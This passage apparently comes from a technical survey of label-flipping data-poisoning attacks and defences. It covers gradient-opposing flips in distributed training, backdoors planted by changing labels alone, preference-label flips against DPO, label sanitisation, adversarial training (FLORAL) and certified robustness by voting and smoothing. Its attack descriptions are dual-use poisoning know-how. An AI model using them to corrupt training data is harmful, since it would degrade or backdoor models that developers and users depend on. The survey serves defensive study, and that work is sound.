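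The difference is larger for logistic regression. With the target at w = −0.36, flipping the label of the point at 3 changes the gradient by 3, but adding a copy of that point with the false label changes it by only 0.77. The attacker would need about eight copies to match the effect of two flips. Adding points also enlarges the data set, and repeated inputs with contradictory labels are easy to search for.

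### Corrupting gradients

In distributed training, several machines compute gradients on their own data and a server combines them to update a shared model. A malicious machine can send any vector, without computing it from data. An attacker who can only change labels can choose from far fewer gradients, because each possible set of labels gives one gradient and the inputs determine its size.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, asked how much damage an attacker can still do when it can only flip labels. Their attacker has access to a fraction k of each batch and may flip a fraction b of the labels there, so it can flip at most a fraction kb of all labels. In every round, it uses the current model and the honest gradient to choose the flips that most reduce the inner product of the resulting gradient with the honest one.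 Because the server averages the gradients, each flip contributes separately to this inner product. The attacker can therefore find the best flips for that round by sorting their contributions, though these may not be the best flips over the whole of training.

The attack was tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10), using softmax regression (logistic regression extended to several classes) and a small neural network. Flipping the labels chosen by the attack generally lowered test accuracy more than flipping the same number at random, and false labels on as little as 5 per cent of the data had a measurable effect.

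Label flips reduced the neural network's accuracy almost as much as Little-is-Enough, a well-known gradient attack. In the version tested, each malicious machine shifts every coordinate of the average honest gradient by three standard deviations, in the direction opposite to its sign. The server combined the gradients using the median or a trimmed mean of each coordinate, rules meant to limit the influence of extreme values. The flips may escape these rules because genuine inputs with permitted labels produce gradients that resemble honest ones.

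The two attacks did not have equal access to the data, however. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi matched the fraction of flipped labels to the fraction of malicious machines, so an attacker who flips only some of the labels within reach has access to a larger share of the data than the gradient attacker does. They also found that, for the same total number of flips, wide access was often more damaging than many flips in a small part of the data. An attacker with more labels to choose from can pick more damaging ones. Zhao and colleagues' attacker can choose among all the labels, so PGA's results at a given budget are for the most favourable access possible.

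Their attacker can also change an image's label from round to round, depending on what the model has learned so far. PGA contaminates the data set once, before training starts, so its attacker needs no further access but cannot react to the training.

### Planting triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, typically a pattern such as a small mark on an image, to some training inputs and gives those inputs a chosen label. A backdoor is difficult to detect because the model's accuracy on a clean test set can look normal. In a linear classifier, for example, if the trigger is a feature that is always zero in ordinary data, its weight has no effect on ordinary predictions. An availability attack with flipped labels cannot go undetected in this way, because its purpose is to lower accuracy.

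This secrecy requires more access, since the attacker has to place the pattern in the training inputs and later in the input at the time of the attack. Label flips alone cannot create such a backdoor in a linear model, because the trained weights are a sum of training inputs, and a feature that is zero in all of them keeps a weight of zero under any labels. The attacker can only exploit a pattern that some training inputs already contain or resemble. This is less of an obstacle in deep networks. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe work by Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) in which carefully chosen labels were enough to plant a backdoor.

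The next table sets the main methods side by side. "Training runs" are the models an attacker must train to compute the attack.

| Method | What is changed | Objective | Learner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | Labels | Small angle to target weights | SVM, logistic regression, LS-SVM | One training run per step, with 50 restarts |
| ALFA | Labels | New model fits false labels better than the clean model does | SVM | One weighted training run and a linear program per round |
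| alfa-cr | Labels | Hinge loss on true labels | SVM | One training run per step, at least B steps |
| alfa-tilt | Labels | Large turn of the hyperplane | SVM | One training run per random draw |
| Correlated clusters | Labels | Errors on true labels | SVM | At least B² training runs |
| Knapsack attack (Mei and Zhu) | Labels | Low loss of a fixed target model | Most two-class learners | No training runs once the target is known |
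| sGDS (Vasu and colleagues) | Labels | Errors on validation data | Two-class learners | One boosted ensemble, then one training run per round |
| Greedy preference attack (Yang and colleagues) | Preference marks | Match target weights | DPO with fixed features | No training runs in the search, one pass over the data per flip |
| Per-round flips (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi) | Labels, anew in each round | Oppose the honest gradient | Softmax regression, small networks | One sort per round, with access throughout training |
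| Feature attack (Mei and Zhu) | Inputs | Match target weights | SVM | One training run per gradient step |
| Little-is-Enough | Gradients | Lower accuracy | Models trained across several machines | Mean and spread of honest gradients in each round |

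## Defences and guarantees against changed labels

Zhao and colleagues give no defence algorithm in their paper, although their abstract announces one that identifies the points an attacker is most likely to target. They also introduce their experiments as an evaluation of attacks and defences, but report results only for attacks. On defence, they offer only a short discussion of why the problem is hard and two suggestions for later work.

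They see two difficulties in defending against changed labels. The defender cannot easily predict which labels will be flipped, because the best flips depend on the attacker's goal, which the defender does not know. Most existing defences also need some examples whose labels are known to be correct, and these are expensive when only experts can supply the labels.

The first suggested defence is to look for typical features of flipped points. In the paper's plots of 100 artificial points, the flipped points form two clusters and most lie far from the centre of the data. A defender who has found one false label could therefore check the points around it. The evidence is weak because all the plots share one target. A straight line that crosses the original boundary contradicts the original labels in two separate regions, so the two clusters may reflect this target rather than label attacks in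 general.

The second suggestion is to treat the attack as a game in which the learner can also act, for example by penalising users caught giving false labels. Goldblum and colleagues cite a game-theoretic analysis of label-flipping attacks on SVMs that Zhang and Zhu published in the same year.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

The defence in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* changes labels that disagree with those of nearby points. For each training point, the defender finds the k nearest neighbours and their most common label. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a chosen threshold, the defender assigns it to the point. With ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.8, a message labelled "spam" is relabelled "legitimate" if at least eight of its neighbours are labelled "legitimate". The rule works best far from the decision boundary, where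 correctly labelled points of one class surround a mislabelled point.

Clusters of flips like those in the plots of Zhao and colleagues defeat this rule. In the middle of a cluster, most neighbours of a flipped point also have false labels, so its label agrees with most of the labels around it. If eight of the ten neighbours of an untouched point have false labels, the defender even replaces its true label with a false one. An attacker who knows the rule can flip labels in tight groups, though this may mean choosing some less damaging flips.

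Filters that remove suspicious points can also fail against attacks designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) evaded several common filters and raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 per cent by adding 3 per cent of malicious points. Their attacker injected points instead of flipping labels. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed, so testing a defence against a fixed attack can make it look much better than it is.

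For deep networks, the defender must also choose how to measure the distance between inputs. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines FLIP, Jha, Hayase and Oh's method for planting a backdoor by changing only labels. On CIFAR-10, flipping 3 per cent of the labels makes a network assign 99.7 per cent of the chosen class's images to the attacker's class when they carry the trigger. Defenders usually search for false labels in the features of a network trained on those same labels. Such a network has learned to place mislabelled images near the class of their false label, so comparing them with their neighbours no longer reveals the error.

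In an attack that relabels dogs as cats, a nearest-neighbour test on these features ranked a flipped label as more suspicious than a genuine one about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. On features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without the labels, the same test did so about 97 per cent of the time. The label sanitisation rule measures distance between the inputs themselves, which false labels cannot alter.

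Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. Against an attack that makes the network classify trucks as deer, their best test compared each image with the average image features of each class. It removed the backdoor by deleting 6 per cent of the data, while SPECTRE, an earlier defence, deleted 20 per cent of every class and left a less accurate model. On three other pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. Dey and Islam also tried their tests against an attacker who had the defender's features and scoring code and could choose which labels to flip, but could not recompute the whole attack. This attacker first got past the test that had done best against fixed attacks. They do not claim that their defence is robust to a fully adaptive attacker.

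### Training against random and simulated flips

A defender can also keep the labels unchanged and make training less sensitive to them. In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov adjusted the SVM's dual problem to account for the average effect of random label flips. That problem contains the products y′ᵢy′ⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ). If each label is wrong independently with probability p, the average product for two different points is (1 − 2p)² times its true value (0.36 times at p = 0.2), while the product of a point with itself does not change. Using these averages spreads the dual variables over more points, so no single label has much influence. An attacker chooses which labels to flip, however, so the assumption of independent, equally likely flips does not hold.

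Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, simulate an attacker during training instead. Their method, FLORAL, repeats these steps for a kernel SVM:

1. Find the points with the largest dual variables, up to a set number.
2. Choose some of them at random and flip their labels.
3. Move the dual variables one gradient step towards the SVM solution for these labels, and project them back onto the allowed range.

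The next round starts again from the original training labels, and the simulated attacker chooses flips afresh. Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner moves first and the attacker responds. Training points that already have false labels tend to have large dual variables, and the simulated attacker often flips their labels back. This probably explains why FLORAL corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the false labels.

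The experiment used 2,000 artificial points that form two crescents. The attacker flipped the labels of points far from the boundary of a linear classifier. The table gives the percentage accuracy of SVMs with an RBF kernel and C = 10 on test points with clean labels, averaged over five runs.

| Labels flipped | No defence | Label sanitisation | Clustering filter | Correction for random flips | FLORAL |
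|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 95.7 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 86.8 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 82.3 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 77.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 72.1 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 76.8 |

These are the accuracies at the end of training. Bal and colleagues also report the highest accuracy reached at any point, but a defender without clean labels would not know when to stop training to get it.

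FLORAL improved accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over an undefended SVM and barely reduced it on clean data. Label sanitisation reduced accuracy by nearly 9 points when every label was correct, and made no difference to it with 15 and 20 per cent of labels flipped. The correction for random flips gave lower accuracy than no defence with 10, 20 and 25 per cent flipped.

The gain was much smaller on film reviews. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4 per cent and a plain SVM on the same features 85.8, while the fine-tuned language model RoBERTa fell to 77.2. Most of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from using an SVM as the final classifier, without any simulated flips. Label sanitisation fell to 70.6 per cent, so here it did far more harm than good. (Bal and colleagues abbreviate it to LS-SVM, which has nothing to do with least squares.)

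All the attackers in these tests chose their flips without taking the defence into account. Bal and colleagues also tried the greedy attack from the label sanitisation paper and two attacks from Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, but not PGA. FLORAL's simulated attacker rarely flips reserve vectors, whose dual variables are zero but which can be the most damaging points to mislabel. An attacker who knew this might concentrate on them. The crescent test included roughly this kind of attack, flipping distant points, and FLORAL still helped, but those flips were not designed to defeat it.

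### Removing influential comparisons

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) defend the simplified form of DPO that they had attacked in earlier work. Flipping comparison i changes its gradient by a vector of length sᵢ = β‖dᵢ‖, where dᵢ is the difference between the two answers' features. This length does not depend on which answer the person preferred, so the defender can compute it from contaminated data and the attacker cannot alter it. If the attacker can flip at most K comparisons, the defender deletes the K with the largest sᵢ before training. A softer version gives them less weight instead. In both versions, the defender leaves the loss itself unchanged and does not try to identify the false comparisons.

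Yang and colleagues bound the distance between the average gradient after trimming and attack and the gradient on all N clean comparisons. Let S be the sum of the K largest scores and δ the next largest. The distance is at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term accounts for the loss of genuine data, and the second for flips among the remaining comparisons. The bound holds for every set of K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence.

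Yet ordinary DPO, which does no trimming, has a smaller bound, since K flips move its average gradient by at most S/N. The formula for trimming therefore limits the damage but gives no reason to prefer trimming. Trimming helps if the deleted comparisons are similar enough to the rest that losing them does less harm than the flips would have done. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee does not rank the methods, but in their experiments hard trimming was most useful when the attacker concentrated on high-impact comparisons.

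### Certificates and attacks

PGA can show that a model is fragile but not that it is safe, because even if 50 runs fail to change a prediction with 20 flips, a better search might succeed. A certificate for a prediction is a number r with a proof that no choice of up to r label flips changes that prediction. If PGA changes a prediction with 20 flips and the same model's certificate for that prediction is 6, the smallest successful attack needs between 7 and 20 flips.

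A certificate remains valid when the attacker knows the defence, because the proof covers every attack within the budget. It is also useful when the data are already contaminated. If a prediction is certified for r flips and at most r of the recorded labels are false, training on the true labels would have given the same prediction, because the true labels are within r flips of the recorded ones. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated number of flips.

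### Voting among separately trained models

The simplest certificate comes from a vote among models. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training labels into k parts and trains one model on each. The division depends only on the inputs, so changing a label cannot move a point to another part. Each changed label therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

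Suppose 11 models vote on an e-mail, and 8 choose spam and 3 choose legitimate. If an attacker overturns one vote, the count becomes 7 to 4. Overturning a second makes it 6 to 5, so the verdict is still spam. Overturning a third makes it 5 to 6 and changes the verdict. The certificate therefore covers two flips, which is the lead of 5 votes divided by 2 and rounded down.

With an even number of models, the vote can tie, and Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the classes. If 10 models vote 7 to 3 for spam, two overturned votes produce a tie. The certificate therefore covers two flips if the order favours spam, and only one otherwise.

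Splitting the training set into more parts allows larger certificates, since k models can never certify more than k/2 flips, but each model then learns from fewer labels. To compensate, Levine and Feizi let every model use all the training inputs without their labels, which is safe if the attacker can change only labels. On CIFAR-10, they first learned image features from the unlabelled inputs and then trained a simple classifier on each part.

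| Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips covered for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Increasing the number of models from 50 to 1,000 lowers the vote's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. When each model was trained only on the images in its own part, the vote of 1,000 models was just 44.5 per cent accurate, and it certified fewer than half the test images against a single change.

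### Noise on the training labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* obtains certificates from deliberate noise. Imagine that the defender flips every training label independently with probability q, trains a classifier, records its prediction and repeats this without end. The final prediction is the more frequent one, and p is its frequency. Changing r labels beforehand makes only a limited difference to the distribution of noisy labels, so it cannot overturn a large majority. The prediction stays the same for every r that satisfies

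r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q)))

With p = 0.99, the certificate covers four flips at q = 0.3 but none at q = 0.1, because weaker noise does less to hide the attacker's changes. But stronger noise usually makes the classifiers disagree more, which lowers p.

The defender does not have to train all these classifiers, because the method uses ridge regression, whose output is a fixed weighted sum of the labels. The random flips therefore contribute independent terms to the sum, and the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a sum strays from its average, gives a guaranteed lower limit on p without sampling.

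One experiment used Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, with q = 0.0001. At that noise level, the formula certifies 23 flips only if the less frequent prediction has a probability below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by sampling in practice. The smoothed classifier achieved a certified accuracy of 81.3 per cent at 23 flips. On the same data, a fairly simple attack on an undefended classifier could change more than 99 per cent of its predictions, using at most 23 flips for each.

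### Exact certificates

Voting and smoothing usually certify fewer flips than the model can withstand. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips that cannot change the prediction, so an attacker who chooses the labels well can change it with one more.

For an LS-SVM, the defender can find this number by sorting the shifts, because each flip shifts the output by a fixed amount. In the earlier least-squares example with inputs 1, 2, −1 and −3, the most damaging flip lowers the weight from 7/16 to 1/16 and a second makes it negative, so the exact certificate is one flip.

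Certifying an SVM requires the mixed-integer program of Sabanayagam and colleagues. The solver searches for the worst-case label flips, as an attacker would, but it can also prove that no allowed flips would change a prediction. On a two-class graph of linked papers with 20 training labels, their certified accuracy against one flip, chosen separately for each test paper, was 79.1 per cent for the most robust graph network and 22.7 per cent for a network that ignored the links. For neural networks, the certificates are exact only at infinite width, though they hold with high probability for wide finite networks. Kernel SVMs need no such condition, so a defender could apply the certificates to the SVMs that Zhao and colleagues attacked, provided the training set was small enough.

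Mohgaonkar and colleagues use exact certificates to improve the guarantee from the vote. In the usual count, the defender assumes that a single flip can overturn any model. In the vote of 8 to 3, suppose the defender knows that overturning the eight spam votes takes 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 flips. The attacker must overturn three of those votes, which takes at least 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 flips, so the certificate now covers four flips instead of two. With more than two classes, the attacker must also choose which class each overturned model switches to, but the defender can still find the combination that requires the fewest flips in polynomial time.

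This makes having many models less important. When the number of label flips needed to change each network's prediction was known, ten very wide networks on CIFAR-10 withstood up to 26.5 per cent more flips for the median test image than 1,000 networks under the usual count. Training ten networks takes far less effort, but calculating the exact number of flips for each requires either a squared loss or the special conditions that make the SVM problem easy.

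*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compares a method that divides up the labels with the exact certificates of Sabanayagam and colleagues on the same kind of graph. With 5 per cent of the labels flipped, the certified accuracy was 66.5 per cent for the method that divides up the labels and 68.7 per cent for the exact certificates. With 10 per cent flipped, the figures were 36.2 and 32.6 per cent. No method can certify a higher accuracy than the exact certificate for the same model, so the 36.2 per cent must come from a different and more robust classifier.

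The certificates in the next table cover much smaller budgets than the 30 per cent in the transfer experiments of Zhao and colleagues:

| Method | Data | Training labels | Flips covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Dogfish | 1,800 | 23 (1.3%) | 81.3% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 175 (0.35%) | 50% |
| Voting | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 392 (0.8%) | 50% |
| Voting | MNIST digits | 60,000 | 645 (1.1%) | 50% |
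| Voting | German traffic signs | 39,209 | 176 (0.4%) | 50% |
| Exact | Linked papers | 20 | 1 (5%) | 79.1% |

All these figures are for an attacker who can choose a new set of flips for each test input. Certificates can be much stronger when the attacker must use one set of flips for the whole test set, as the earlier results of Sabanayagam and colleagues showed.

### Errors that no learner can rule out

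Learning theory limits what any defence can guarantee. Suppose that a fraction ε of all inputs belong to a rare type whose members share one true label, which the learner can infer only from their labels in the training data. If an attacker makes both labels equally common among the rare training examples, the learner has to guess. If it gives the whole type one label and guesses wrong, its error is ε. How large ε can be depends on what the attacker controls.

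Kearns and Li studied malicious errors, in which the attacker controls each training example with probability η and may replace both its input and its label. If a rare type of input has probability ε, genuine examples of it make up (1 − η)ε of the data. The attacker replaces every example it controls with a rare input carrying the false label, so the true and false labels are equally common among rare inputs when η = (1 − η)ε. The unavoidable error is therefore η/(1 − η), or 11 per cent when η is 10 per cent. Later work on label flips has called this noise stochastic, although only the selection of examples is random and the attacker chooses their replacements.

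In the "nasty noise" model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), the attacker sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to corrupt. The attacker can therefore target the rare examples, which make up a fraction ε of the data, and falsify half of them. This corrupts ε/2 of the data, so an attacker who controls a fraction η can do it for ε up to 2η. At 10 per cent corruption, the unavoidable error is 20 per cent.

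Their model also allows the attacker to replace inputs, but this attack needs only label flips. The limit of 2η therefore applies to the attacker of Zhao and colleagues, who may choose any labels in the training set. The argument for η/(1 − η), however, needs false inputs. If the attacker could only flip the labels of a random tenth of the examples, about nine in ten rare examples would keep their true label, and a learner with enough data could follow the majority.

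Both limits describe the worst possible data, and a learner can do far better on easier data. Levine and Feizi built a specialised version of their vote that was 95.5 per cent accurate at telling handwritten 1s from 7s. Every correct prediction was certified against up to 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels, or 46 per cent. Presumably the images alone separate the two digits so clearly that the learner needs the labels mainly to tell which group is which.
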